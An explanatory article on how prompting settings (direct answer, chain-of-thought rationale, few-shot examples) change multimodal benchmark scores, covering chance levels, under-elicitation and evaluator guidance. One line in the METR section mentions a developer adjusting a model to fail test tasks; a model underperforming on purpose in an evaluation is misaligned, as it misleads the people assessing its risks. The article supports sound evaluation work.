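# Zero-shot, chain-of-thought and in-context prompting as ways of testing multimodal models

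## The three settings and how a question becomes a score

A multimodal model takes images or video together with text and replies in text. Researchers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and report each model's accuracy, the percentage of questions it got right. Accuracy depends on the model, the questions and how the evaluator asks them, though leaderboards seldom mention how the questions were asked. An evaluator may allow only the answer, ask the model to reason in writing first, or put a few solved questions before the real one. Papers usually call these settings zero-shot, chain-of-thought and in-context (or few-shot) prompting, respectively. The same model can get quite different scores on the same questions depending on the setting.

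The general term for such a choice is "elicitation setting". It covers how the test presents a question to the model and how much room the model has to reply, but not the question itself.

### One question, from image to score

*Look Light, Think Heavy* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes a geometry question that illustrates the path from question to score. The image is a figure marked as not to scale. The text asks for the value of x and offers five options: A (90), B (120), C (144), D (156) and E (168). The correct answer is C. An evaluation program combines the image, question, options and an instruction into one input, called the prompt. The model, here Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct from the Chinese company Alibaba, then writes a reply.

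The program must then find an answer in that reply, using a rule called the readout. Here the model ended with a letter in a box, as in mathematical typesetting, so a readout need only extract the letter and compare it with C. If the readout finds no answer, the reply is a parse failure, which the evaluator may count as wrong or replace with a random guess. The accuracy is the number of matches divided by the number of questions. Jin and colleagues drew 200 questions for this part of their test from MathVerse, a collection of mathematics problems with diagrams, so each question counted for half a percentage point.

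The instruction for a direct answer, meaning one with no reasoning before it, can be as short as "Please generate the answer directly." Asked for a direct answer, the model chose E, which is wrong. The alternative is to ask the model to reason first and then give its final answer. When asked to do this, the model wrote that four angles, x/6, x/4, x/3 and x/2, lie along a straight line and so add up to 180 degrees. It put them over a common denominator, got 15x/12 = 180, and arrived at x = 144 and the letter C. Reasoning written out before the final answer is called a rationale, or chain of thought, which most papers shorten to CoT.

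Jin and colleagues put the difference in two lines of notation. Write *M* for the model, *I* for the image, *q* for the question and *p* for the instruction. Direct answering is then

*a* = *M*(*I*, *p*_d, *q*)

and answering with a rationale is

*r*, *a* = *M*(*I*, *p*_c, *q*),

where *a* is the answer and *r* the rationale. The image and the question do not change. Nor does an ordinary accuracy take any account of *r*: a right letter after a faulty derivation earns full credit, and a sound derivation with a slip in its last line earns none.

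The order of writing matters because these models generate a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the prompt and all the tokens before it. Under the direct instruction, the model gives the letter almost at once, so it has to do any solving without writing it down. When the model writes a rationale first, the letter also depends on the equation 15x/12 = 180, which is already in the reply.

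However, the same paper also has a case in which OpenAI's GPT-4o answered correctly without a rationale and incorrectly with one. A hexagon holds the numbers 6, 4, 7, 1 and 9 and one gap, and the options for the gap are 0, 9, 8 and 3. Answering directly, GPT-4o chose 3, which is correct. With a rationale, it tried sums of opposite pairs, sums of three and averages, settled temporarily on 6, which is not among the options, and finally chose 8.

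To turn the geometry question into a few-shot test, the evaluator puts solved questions, called in-context examples or shots, before it in the prompt. The first might be a simpler figure in which the angles x and 2x share a straight line, with its own options and the correct letter. A second solved figure follows, and then the real question with its answer left blank. The examples do not change the model's parameters, so nothing carries over to the next test question unless the prompt includes them again. An example may give only the correct letter or also show the working (x + 2x = 180, so x = 60), and the model tends to reply in the same form.

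### Two choices, four combinations

As that last detail shows, the usual list of three settings mixes two separate decisions: whether the model writes a rationale, and whether the prompt contains solved examples. A zero-shot prompt contains no solved examples, but it may still ask for a rationale.

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, tested all four combinations on one model, OpenAI's text-davinci-002. Their questions were text only, but the layout is the same for images. The percentages below are accuracies on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems. The few-shot row uses eight examples.

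| | Direct answer | Rationale first |
|---|---|---|
| **No solved examples (zero-shot)** | The question and a request for the answer: 17.7% | The question and a request to think step by step: 78.7% |
| **Solved examples (few-shot)** | Examples that show answers only: 33.8% | Examples that show working and answers: 93.0% |

Each row shows the effect of the rationale, which adds 61 points without examples and 59 with them. Each column shows the effect of the examples, which add 16 points to direct answers and 14 when there is a rationale. Most of the difference between 17.7% and 93.0% therefore comes from the rationale rather than the examples. The pattern was similar on GSM8K, a harder set of school mathematics problems, where the rationale added 30 to 33 points and the examples 5 to 8.

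These effects were measured on one text model from 2022 doing arithmetic, so their sizes can't be assumed to hold for images or current models. Even with that model, asking for a rationale did not help on every kind of question. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, it lowered zero-shot accuracy from 68.8% to 64.6%.

Some newer models also fit the table badly. Reasoning models are trained to write long reasoning before they answer, whether or not the prompt asks for it, so they may produce a rationale in the left-hand column too. The natural comparison for a reasoning model is often its backbone, the model it was trained from.

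### The benchmarks

A few benchmarks recur in work on these settings. *MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) contains about 11,500 questions with images from college exams, quizzes and textbooks in 30 subjects, 94% of them multiple-choice. *MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) is a harder version. It removes questions that text-only models could answer, raises the number of options from four to as many as ten, and adds a second copy of each of the 1,730 remaining questions, with the whole question shown in a screenshot or photograph.

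*MMBench* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2023) focuses more on everyday visual skills. It covered 20 abilities, from locating an object to judging how two people are related, and the revised 2024 version has 3,217 questions with two to four options each. ScienceQA consists of science questions, mostly at elementary or middle-school level. MathVista collects mathematics questions that depend on an image.

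### What a guess would score

An accuracy score means little without the chance level, which is the accuracy to expect from picking an option at random on every question. A random guess among *k* options has a 1/*k* chance of being right, so the geometry question above has a chance level of 20%. For a benchmark, the chance level is the average of 1/*k* over its questions.

The number of options can therefore move a score without any change in what the model knows. In MMMU-Pro, the random-choice score fell from 24.9% with four options to 12.8% with the enlarged set. (It stays above 10% because not every question reached ten options.) GPT-4o, one of the leading models of 2024, fell from 64.7% to 54.0% over the same change. Yue and colleagues took the drop as a sign that the extra options make guessing less effective, and a little algebra gives an idea of how much of it that could explain. Suppose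 that a model either knows the answer or guesses blindly. If it knows a share *s* of the answers and the chance level is *c*, then

accuracy = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *c*, and so *s* = (accuracy − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

This gives a known share of 53% with four options and 47% with the larger set, a fall of about 6 points, compared with 10.7 points for the raw scores. The assumption is crude, because a model that can rule out two of four options is not guessing blindly, and it may be more likely to pick a new wrong option than an old one. Still, the calculation is reason enough not to compare raw accuracies across different numbers of options.

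On MMMU's 900 validation questions, random guessing scores 22.1%, while always choosing the most frequent option in each subject scores 26.8%, so a score of 27% is little evidence of ability. The scoring rule can also lower the score expected from chance. For MMBench, Liu and colleagues asked the model each question once per option, shifting the options by one place each time, and gave credit only if every answer was correct. On a four-option question, four independent random guesses would all be correct about 0.4% of the time.

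A score far below chance usually points to a fault in the test. In Kojima and colleagues' Coin Flip task, the model must say whether a coin still shows heads after several people have flipped it or left it alone. There are only two possible answers, yet the zero-shot accuracy for direct answers was 12.8%. Changing only the phrase that prompts for the final answer raised it to 53.8%. Neither figure is evidence of skill, but the first would lead a reader to think the model does much worse than guessing.

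### How the conventions arose

Today's testing practices date from 2022 and 2023, though the models of those years are now outdated. *Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022) described a family of DeepMind models that accepted images and text in any sequence. The researchers tested them with up to 32 solved examples in the prompt, a method taken from text models such as GPT-3. It suited a model trained only on web data and not to follow instructions, because the examples showed both the task and the form an answer should take. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers scored each option by its probability as a continuation of the prompt, rather than reading a written reply.

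The prompt for their "zero-shot" results still contained two examples from the task, with the images left out. By the definition used here, that is a few-shot prompt with text-only examples, so the figures are not strictly comparable with later zero-shot results.

The use of rationales came from work on text. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the bare answers in solved examples with worked ones. With eight such examples, Google's PaLM 540B achieved the best result then known on GSM8K. Some months later, Kojima and colleagues dropped the examples and added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. The model generated a rationale in the first pass. In the second, it received that rationale followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, among A through E, the answer is", which it completed. Solved examples can make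 the second pass unnecessary because they show the model how an answer should end, but somebody has to write them for each task, and Kojima and colleagues found that accuracy fell when the examples were of a different type from the test question.

By 2023 many developers were training multimodal models to follow instructions, and two of the main benchmarks of that year made zero-shot testing the default. For fairness, Liu and colleagues gave every model the same prompt, which contained the question, the lettered options and a request to select the correct one. They also tried adding solved examples and rationales, but the results were not encouraging. For MMMU, Yue and colleagues used the prompt that each model's makers supplied. Where there was none, they used the validation questions to find the wording that worked best. They also set aside five questions per subject for few-shot tests.

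MMBench uses a common prompt, with the same wording and setting for every model. MMMU uses a tuned prompt, chosen separately for each model because it scores best or because the model's makers recommend it. The difference matters most when two models have close scores, since their order may change with the prompt. A change of order caused by the prompt or setting alone is called a rank reversal.

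Neither default settled whether the model should write a rationale. For MMMU-Pro, Yue and colleagues ran both kinds of prompt and reported the higher score. The direct prompt is "Answer directly with the option letter from the given choices." The other requires a last line consisting of the word "Answer" and a letter, and ends "Think step by step before answering." *Learning to Group and Order* (2026), a November paper on training models for visual tasks, still uses almost the same pair of instructions to compare the two settings.

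## Deciding what the score should stand for

An MMBench score shows how well a model does when prompted in one particular way, while an MMMU-Pro score shows how well it does when prompted in the better of two ways. An evaluator has to decide which kind of score they want before choosing a prompt, even when testing only one model.

### Three quantities

Let *A*(*m*, *s*) be the accuracy of model *m* on a benchmark in elicitation setting *s*. An evaluator can compute three quantities from these accuracies.

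Accuracy under one fixed procedure is a single value,

*A*(*m*, *s*₀),

where *s*₀ is a setting that the evaluator fixes in advance. Accuracy in ordinary use is a weighted average,

*U*(*m*) = Σ *w*(*s*) × *A*(*m*, *s*),

where *w*(*s*) is the share of real requests that arrive in setting *s*, and the shares add up to 1. The best accuracy reachable with a stated amount of effort is a maximum,

*B*(*m*, *S*) = max *A*(*m*, *s*) over all *s* in *S*,

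where *S* is the set of settings that the evaluator is prepared to try.

Kojima and colleagues' results on MultiArith show how far apart these scores can be. If the fixed procedure is the zero-shot direct prompt, the model's accuracy is 17.7%. Suppose three quarters of users type only the question and the rest also ask for step-by-step reasoning, which raises accuracy to 78.7%. Accuracy in ordinary use is then 0.75 × 17.7 + 0.25 × 78.7, or about 33%. The maximum is 78.7% with zero-shot prompts alone and 93.0% if solved examples are also allowed.

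Choosing the weights is the hard part of computing the average. Ideally they come from a sample of real requests, but researchers often weight a collection of prompts equally. *State of What Art?* (2024), a study of how text models respond to reworded instructions, defined average performance this way, alongside maximum performance, and *Evalita-LLM* (2025), a benchmark for Italian, adopted its notation. An equal-weight average measures robustness to rewording, which matches ordinary use only if users choose among the wordings at random. It can still show that a high score depends on the wording. On one task about rhyming words, two small, now outdated models each scored 0.74 with their best instruction, but averaged 0.17 and 0.15 over all the instructions.

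### Why the best score is only a lower bound

If a set *T* contains every setting in *S* and some others, then *B*(*m*, *S*) ≤ *B*(*m*, *T*), because the best setting in *S* is still available in *T*. No evaluator can try every possible prompt, example set and length of reasoning, so the best score found is a lower bound on what the model can do. A high score therefore shows that the model has the ability, but a low score shows only that the settings tried did not bring it out.

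How much a wider search adds depends on the task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute gave models far more tokens than usual and let them submit answers repeatedly. Their tasks used text and code rather than images. On Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert-level questions from many disciplines, raising the budget from the typical 64,000 tokens per attempt to 5 million added 11.9 percentage points on average. On FrontierMath, which has very hard mathematics problems, going from 1 million to 10 million added an average of 11.7. The gains on both varied widely between models. On HealthBench, which tests medical conversations, the gain was only 0.3 points on the benchmark's own scale, and every model had levelled off within the usual budget.

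For its cybersecurity tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of points to the success rate, so a score from a single budget doesn't show how high the rate can go. Even if the curve flattens, McFadyen and colleagues point out, another technique might still raise the score. But other techniques may also bring no improvement. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared specialised tools from Anthropic and OpenAI with the default software that METR, a nonprofit evaluator, uses to run models as agents. The developers' tools did no better for the two models tested, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

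A determined user could also try methods other than prompting. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) found in *The Elicitation Game* that fine-tuning (training the model further) recovers hidden abilities more reliably than prompting.

The lower-bound argument has two conditions. First, the evaluator must confirm the winning setting on fresh questions, because the argument concerns true accuracies and the best of many measured scores tends to be partly luck. Second, the successes must be real, and they may not be if the model has memorised the answers or the test leaks them. In half of their runs, McFadyen and colleagues told the model whether each submission was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, from which they had removed the multiple-choice questions, the gain from the larger budget was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. On a five-option question, a model that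 learns after each try whether it was right can find the answer within five tries by guessing, so this form of elicitation would be worthless on MMBench or most of MMMU.

### Which decision needs which quantity

A company choosing a model to read invoices will write the prompt itself, so it needs each model's maximum score across the prompts it could afford to run in production. *State of What Art?* recommends the maximum for this case, with a new sample of questions to check the chosen prompt. If the product is a chat window where people upload photographs and type their own prompts, the company needs each model's average score across the prompts they would type.

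For products with prompts that users can see, *State of What Art?* proposes a combined score, the maximum multiplied by 1 − (maximum − average). The rhyming model, with a maximum of 0.74 and an average of 0.17, gets about 0.32. The score penalises fragile models, but 0.32 is not the share of correct answers a user would see, and a buyer with reasonable weights would learn more from the plain average.

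Using the maximum score can also make a product look better than it is. McFadyen and colleagues normally scored each run by its best submission. When they used the first or last submission instead, which they considered arguably closer to real use, scores fell on most benchmarks. The fall was largest on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one, and a patient would have no way of knowing which to keep.

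Tracking progress requires a fixed procedure. Otherwise, scores may rise from one year to the next because of better prompts rather than better models. But the choice of procedure can also affect the trend. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimated the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete with an 80% chance of success, measured by the time a skilled person needs. For frontier models, this was roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Among models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens.

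McFadyen and colleagues therefore want evaluators to report accuracy as a function of the budget and to compare generations of models at matched budgets. This is still a fixed procedure, but with several values of *s*₀. For an image benchmark, an evaluator could run a direct prompt and a rationale prompt every year, with several limits on reply length for the rationale prompt. The differences may well be smaller than in cybersecurity, where an agent can test its work and try again, because a model usually can't check its answer to a question about a photograph in this way.

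Judging whether a model has a dangerous ability requires its highest score across prompts. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards if its model can look at photographs of a hazardous laboratory procedure and identify what went wrong in more than half of cases. The model scores 35% when it answers directly, but would score 60% if it wrote a rationale first. An evaluator who runs only the direct prompt will report that the model is below the threshold. The developer then releases it without the safeguards, and users soon discover that it does better when asked for a rationale first.

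This error is called under-elicitation, and an evaluator who stops searching for better prompts too early risks making it. It usually does more harm than the opposite error, which can come from overfitting prompts to the test questions. A developer that overestimates a danger may delay or restrict a product unnecessarily, but it can relax the restrictions later. If it underestimates the danger, it may be unable to undo the release, particularly if it has published the model's parameters.

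### What the guidance asks of evaluators

METR published a set of elicitation guidelines in 2024. They concern agents, which carry out long tasks with tools, but most of the logic carries over to a set of image questions. The target is the ability that someone could reach with a plausible amount of further work on the model. METR gives three reasons for aiming there:

- people may modify the model after a leak or an open release;
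- the users of a widely deployed model will try many approaches;
- a developer might have adjusted the model to fail the particular tasks in the test.

The evaluator improves the prompts and tools on a development set of tasks, then runs a separate test set. METR sorts the remaining failures by how easily someone could fix them. Spurious failures have little to do with ability, such as a refusal, a truncated instruction or a reply in the wrong format. The evaluator should fix these even on the test set, or count the run as a success. Real failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult concept, still count as failures if honest attempts to fix them on the development set did not work. Tradeoffs fall between the two, because a fix for one kind of task may harm performance on another. METR's example is an agent that checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens, which can also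 happen to a model writing a long rationale. Evaluators may fix tradeoffs on the test set, or treat any that remain after work on the development set as real failures.

Under this scheme, a parse failure on an image benchmark would normally be spurious, so counting it as wrong would understate the model's ability. But repairing the reply is inappropriate if the evaluator wants to measure accuracy in ordinary use and the product's own software would have rejected that reply.

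At the end, the evaluators state that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. They do not have to rule out that another team could find a good strategy within a week by trying 100 of them. METR described its recommendations as informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation that followed them. Its later risk assessments combine test scores with other evidence. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, that evidence included the model's reasoning traces and OpenAI's statements about elicitation.

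AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* set out the UK institute's approach in July 2025. Its researchers establish a baseline, choose the type of analysis, run a pilot and guard against leakage between tuning and test data. They try all the prompting methods that might help, including rationales, and report the techniques that failed as well as those that worked. AISI also uses elicitation to represent malicious users with different levels of skill, expertise and computing power. In the notation above, each kind of user has a different set *S*, so the relevant maximum depends on which users the evaluator is worried about.

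In its 2026 work, AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model still solves harder tasks when it gets more compute, which helps determine when to stop adding it.

The newest guidance is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU. It builds on a draft that the US standards agency NIST issued in January 2026. The network treats elicitation more broadly than METR did. The aim may be to measure the upper limit of an ability, reliability or typical performance, and the evaluator must choose the level that suits the purpose. Scoring criteria should always be the same across models, but prompts may differ if the purpose requires it, which raises a question of fairness that a later section covers.

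As a starting point, the network suggests examining two to five questions by hand, tuning on 70–80% of the questions and reporting results on the remaining 20–30%, which nobody examines during tuning. It adds that the absolute size of the sets matters more than the percentages. On a small benchmark of 900 questions, a 30% evaluation set has 270, and for a model near 60% accuracy the 95% margin of error grows from about 3 points on the full benchmark to about 6.

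A voluntary code of practice also covers elicitation for the most advanced models sold in the EU. Developers who sign the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* commit to minimising under-elicitation and to matching both the skill of the relevant misusers and the model's expected use. In effect, they agree to find the model's highest score across one set of settings and to test it under another set that reflects ordinary use.

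### Whose skill does the score describe?

A heavily elicited score may reflect the evaluator's skill as much as the model's. Two teams can start from the same model and questions and report different maximum scores because one writes better prompts. AISI calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and says that current methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks. The EU code indirectly supports this objection, since it also commits developers to provide qualified staff and enough time (20 business days, for example), which would hardly be necessary if any competent person got the same score.

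The best accuracy found depends on who searched for it, so researchers usually state the search effort as part of the result, as in "the best of these 40 prompts, with at most 4,000 tokens per reply." *State of What Art?* used a procedure of this kind for OpenAI's models. It began with about 175 wordings per task, tried them all on 10 questions, kept the best 100 for another 10, and ran the best 10 on the remaining questions. Anyone with the same list of wordings can repeat the search. McFadyen and colleagues likewise limited themselves to simple, general techniques, which gave them a reproducible lower bound rather than the highest score they could get.

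The reply is weaker when the budget is a number of working days, such as "two engineers for a week", because different engineers will try different things. The network asks evaluators to record every setting they tried, what they discarded and why, which lets others see what the search covered.

How much the search for a prompt matters depends on the claim. To show that a model can do something, only the best-scoring setting has to be reproducible by another team on fresh questions, whether it was found by luck or skill. A claim that a model cannot do something rests on the whole search, so readers need to know how broad the search was and who carried it out.

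## Asking for a direct answer or a step-by-step rationale

The first setting to vary on an image benchmark is usually whether the model answers directly or writes a rationale first. This choice can raise or lower scores substantially. When Yue and colleagues tried both prompts on MMMU-Pro in 2024, asking for a rationale raised the score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then Anthropic's leading model, from 42.7% to 55.0%. It lowered the score of LLaVA-OneVision-72B, an open model, by 17 points on questions about art and design. An evaluator who has tried only one of the two prompts can't tell whether the other would raise or lower the score, or by how much.

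### Changing only the instruction

A fair comparison puts every question to the same model twice and changes only the instruction. The images, their resolution, the order of the options, the model version and the decoding all stay the same. Decoding is the procedure that picks each next token, and its most important setting is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is.

The two instructions should also require the final answer in the same form. On most of their tasks, Jin and colleagues required a boxed answer under both instructions, so the same method could extract it from either reply. The MMMU-Pro prompts match less well because only the rationale prompt specifies the last line of the reply. Some of the difference between the two scores could therefore come from the answer format.

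A limit on reply length can also spoil the comparison. *BEAR* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the skills a robot needs to act in the physical world, lists a limit of 512 new tokens for most of the open models tested. That is ample for an option letter, but a long rationale might be cut off before the answer. The evaluator should set the limit high enough that almost no rationale reaches it, and count the replies that do.

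Some models write a rationale even when told not to. In *MME-CoT*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instructed 14 models to give the final answer "without any other output", and five reasoned at length anyway. For those five, the gap between the direct and step-by-step scores does not measure the effect of a rationale. One of them, Mulberry, often produced nonsense in response to the direct prompt. This lowered its direct score, and its apparent average gain from rationales was the largest of all the models. Comparing the average length of replies under the two instructions is a quick way to spot models that ignore the direct prompt.

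At any temperature above zero, a model can also give different answers to the same prompt. Jin and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 and took one reply per question, so some of the changes they saw were due to chance. Running the direct prompt twice shows how many changes to expect from chance. If 8% of answers switch between right and wrong across two identical runs, and 20% switch when the instruction changes, the instruction accounts for only part of the 20%.

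### Answers gained and answers lost

After both runs, each question falls into one of four groups: right both times, wrong both times, wrong and then right, or right and then wrong. The geometry problem on which Qwen2.5-VL-72B moved from E to the correct C is a gain. The hexagon puzzle on which GPT-4o moved from the correct 3 to 8 is a loss. If a rationale gains *g* answers and loses *l* out of *n* questions, its effect is

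effect = *g*/*n* − *l*/*n*.

This is the same as the accuracy with a rationale minus the accuracy without one, because the questions that were right both times count towards both accuracies and cancel out. But the difference between the accuracies does not reveal *g* and *l*. Here is an invented example with 200 questions:

| | Right with a rationale | Wrong with a rationale | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
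| **Right when answering directly** | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| **Wrong when answering directly** | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| **Total** | 120 | 80 | 200 |

Accuracy is 60% with either a direct answer or a step-by-step rationale, but asking for the rationale changed whether the answer was correct on 60 questions, or 30% of the test.

Suppose that half the questions are mathematics and half are counting. On the mathematics questions, asking for a rationale gained 24 right answers and lost 6, an effect of +18 points. On the counting questions, it gained 6 and lost 24, an effect of −18 points. The overall result would badly mislead someone who wants a model to count stock on shelves. Asking for a rationale only on the mathematics questions would give 138 right answers, or 69%, which is higher than either instruction achieves alone.

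The two counts also help to separate a real effect from luck. If the instruction made no difference, each changed answer would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, and the gap between gains and losses would exceed about 2 × √(*g* + *l*) only one time in twenty. This comparison is called McNemar's test. Suppose that 40 of 200 answers change, 25 for the better and 15 for the worse. The effect is +5 points, but luck could easily explain it, because the gap of 10 is below the threshold of about 12.6. With the same share of changed answers, an effect of 3 points would reach the threshold only with about 900 questions, the size of MMMU's validation set.

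The published results below are net effects, so each of them may conceal changes in both directions.

### Where rationales help

In a paper of June 2026, Jin and colleagues tested 14 models on an unusually wide range of tasks. The models had no special training in reasoning and ranged from the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Each answered 3,400 questions under both instructions. The questions covered 12 kinds of task, six mainly about perception and six about reasoning, with 200 questions for most tasks and up to 600 for the broadest. The table gives the average effect across the models, in points, for eight of the tasks.

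| Task | Source of the questions | Average effect of a rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | MathVerse | +6.1 |
| Reasoning across several images | MUIRBench | +4.9 |
| Science | MMMU | +2.9 |
| Logic puzzles | PuzzleVQA | Larger models often gained; smaller ones often gained little or lost |
| Algorithmic puzzles | AlgoPuzzleVQA | Larger models often gained; smaller ones often gained little or lost |
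| Questions that need outside knowledge | A-OKVQA | −3.3 |
| Drawing a box around a described object (visual grounding) | RefCOCO and RefCOCOg | −4.6 |
| Counting objects | Super-CLEVR | −4.8 |

They did not point out a clear effect for the other four tasks, which were reading text in images, general perception, spatial reasoning and resisting false suggestions about an image.

For any one model, a change of 3 to 6 points on 200 questions could be luck. An average over 14 models is steadier, and Jin and colleagues found that mathematics, science and multi-image questions improved for almost all of them. But every model answered the same questions, so an unrepresentative sample would skew all 14 results in the same direction. The models also aren't fully independent, since four are Qwen models from Alibaba and three are from the InternVL3 family. All 14 date from 2024 or the first half of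 2025, and none is among today's leading models.

The gains in mathematics and science fit Yue and colleagues' results on MMMU-Pro, where GPT-4o gained 14.5 points in technology and engineering and 8.2 in science with a rationale, but only 1.6 in art and design. Text-only models show a similar pattern. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) compared zero-shot prompts with and without a rationale on 14 language models and 20 datasets, and also collected the differences reported in earlier papers. Both sets of results showed consistent, substantial gains in mathematics and other symbolic reasoning, and much smaller gains elsewhere. Kojima and colleagues had earlier found a similar pattern in arithmetic and everyday knowledge.

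Sprague and colleagues also found that on MMLU, a text-only exam covering many subjects, the two prompts gave almost the same accuracy unless the question or the reply contained an equals sign. Much of the benefit of asking for a step-by-step rationale came from carrying out symbolic steps, such as working through an equation, although a symbolic solver built for that job did better still.

An evaluator can apply the same marker to stored replies from an image benchmark. Searching the replies as well as the questions is important because the quantities in an image question often appear only in the picture. In the geometry problem, the text is only a request for the value of x, and the first equation appears in the model's rationale.

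The gain of 4.9 points on questions with several images would not be expected from the text-only pattern, since many of these questions involve no calculation. In one, the model has to pick the map that shows overlapping regions like those on a reference map. Jin and colleagues noticed that models tend to describe each image in turn and then reason from the descriptions. Writing these descriptions appears to help in roughly the same way as writing out the steps in arithmetic, by keeping intermediate results available for the next step.

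### Where they cost accuracy

Counting showed the largest average loss in Jin and colleagues' results. In one of their examples, the small model Qwen2.5-VL-7B lists a purple bicycle, a yellow car, a blue scooter and four other vehicles, and concludes that there are seven objects when there are nine. The total matches the list, but the list is incomplete. The next section covers this kind of error in more detail.

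The loss of 3.3 points on knowledge questions differs from the text-only results, where a rationale made little difference to most questions of this kind. A typical question shows a sport and asks which of four famous men people associate with it. Gemini 2.0 Flash correctly chose John McEnroe both with and without a rationale. A rationale adds little when a model can already recognise tennis and connect McEnroe with it.

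Jiang and colleagues measured the effect of asking for a rationale separately on 293 perception questions and 837 reasoning questions. Of the nine models that followed the direct prompt, seven did worse on perception with a rationale, and the other two gained only 0.3 points each. InternVL2.5-8B fell from 64.2% to 57.3% and Qwen2-VL-72B from 75.4% to 68.9%. GPT-4o lost one point, or about three questions. On the reasoning questions, five of the nine improved, with GPT-4o gaining the most at 5.1 points.

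However, this contrast is less impressive because GPT-4o's gain on reasoning is partly a result of how Jiang and colleagues sorted the questions. They first had GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL-7B answer with and without a rationale, and took better results with a rationale as a sign that a group of questions was about reasoning. Human experts then reviewed each question.

Starting accuracy also complicates the comparison. When a model already gets most perception questions right, a rationale can spoil many right answers but correct few wrong ones. The reverse is true of hard reasoning questions. Suppose a rationale spoils 10% of right answers and corrects 10% of wrong ones on both kinds of question. Qwen2-VL-72B started at 75.4% on perception, so it would lose 7.5 points and gain 2.5, a net loss of 5. It started at 36.2% on reasoning, so it would lose 3.6 points and gain 6.4, a net gain of almost 3.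 The measured effects were a loss of 6.5 points on perception and a gain of 2.4 on reasoning. Most of the contrast could therefore arise even if rationales worked equally well on both. To check, an evaluator can report losses as a share of the answers that were initially right and gains as a share of those that were initially wrong.

Starting accuracy can't explain why LLaVA-OneVision-72B lost 17.1 points in art and design. MMMU-Pro has at most 60 questions in each of the four subjects in this group, so the model had a net loss of about 40 correct answers out of roughly 240. Even if every answer had changed, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 31. Yue and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning is less suited to questions of subjective interpretation. The model may also have failed to follow the required format, as they suspect VILA-1.5-40B did when its scores fell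 sharply with rationales. But a general format problem would probably have hurt LLaVA-OneVision in every subject, and it gained 2.3 points in technology and engineering. GPT-4o gained slightly on the same art and design questions, so the subject alone does not determine the effect.

### Larger and smaller models

In text, logic is among the areas where rationales help most. For logic and algorithmic puzzles with images, Jin and colleagues found that larger models often did better with a rationale, while smaller ones often gained little or did worse. These puzzles might ask for the missing number in a pattern, or how many minutes rot takes to spread through a grid of fruit. A larger model can still get a particular question wrong, as GPT-4o did with the hexagon.

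Jiang and colleagues found a similar split between two versions of one model. On reasoning questions, asking for a rationale lowered the accuracy of Qwen2-VL-7B from 30.8% to 26.0% and raised that of Qwen2-VL-72B from 36.2% to 38.6%. The smaller model's accuracy fell even though the researchers had used its own results to help decide which questions counted as reasoning. In the LLaVA-OneVision family, asking for a rationale lowered reasoning accuracy by 3.0 points for the small version and 0.6 for the large one.

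On perception questions, the large Qwen2-VL lost 6.5 points and the small one lost 3.1, while the large LLaVA-OneVision gained 0.3 and the small one lost 3.8. An evaluator who picks a prompt by testing it on the smallest model in a family may therefore choose the wrong one for the largest.

### Pointing at an object and drawing a box around it

Two of the tasks in Qi and colleagues' benchmark require almost the same visual skill, but asking for a rationale raised the score on one and lowered it on the other. In the pointing task, the model gives two coordinates for an object, such as the handle of a tap, and the answer is right if the point lies inside the object's outline. In the box task, the model gives four coordinates for a box around the object. The score is the area shared with the correct box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover. A perfect match scores 100 on the scale below.

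| Model | Pointing, direct | Pointing, rationale | Boxes, direct | Boxes, rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40.6 | 42.7 | 17.1 | 21.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41.8 | 40.7 | 19.7 | 21.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 42.3 | 39.0 | 22.0 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.9 | 30.1 | 16.1 | 26.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.0 | 45.0 | 14.1 | 22.8 |
| GPT-4o | 34.0 | 31.0 | 18.2 | 18.4 |
| GPT-5 | 62.9 | 62.9 | 36.3 | 36.6 |
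| o3 | 53.0 | 51.9 | 31.3 | 32.2 |

All eight proprietary models drew better boxes with a rationale, by 4.2 points on average. Seven of them did worse at pointing, though GPT-5's score fell by only 0.01 points. The average change in pointing was −2.8 points. Boxes earn partial credit, so the count of gained and lost answers does not apply to them directly. An evaluator can instead average the change in score per question, or count a box as right if it scores above a cut-off, such as 50.

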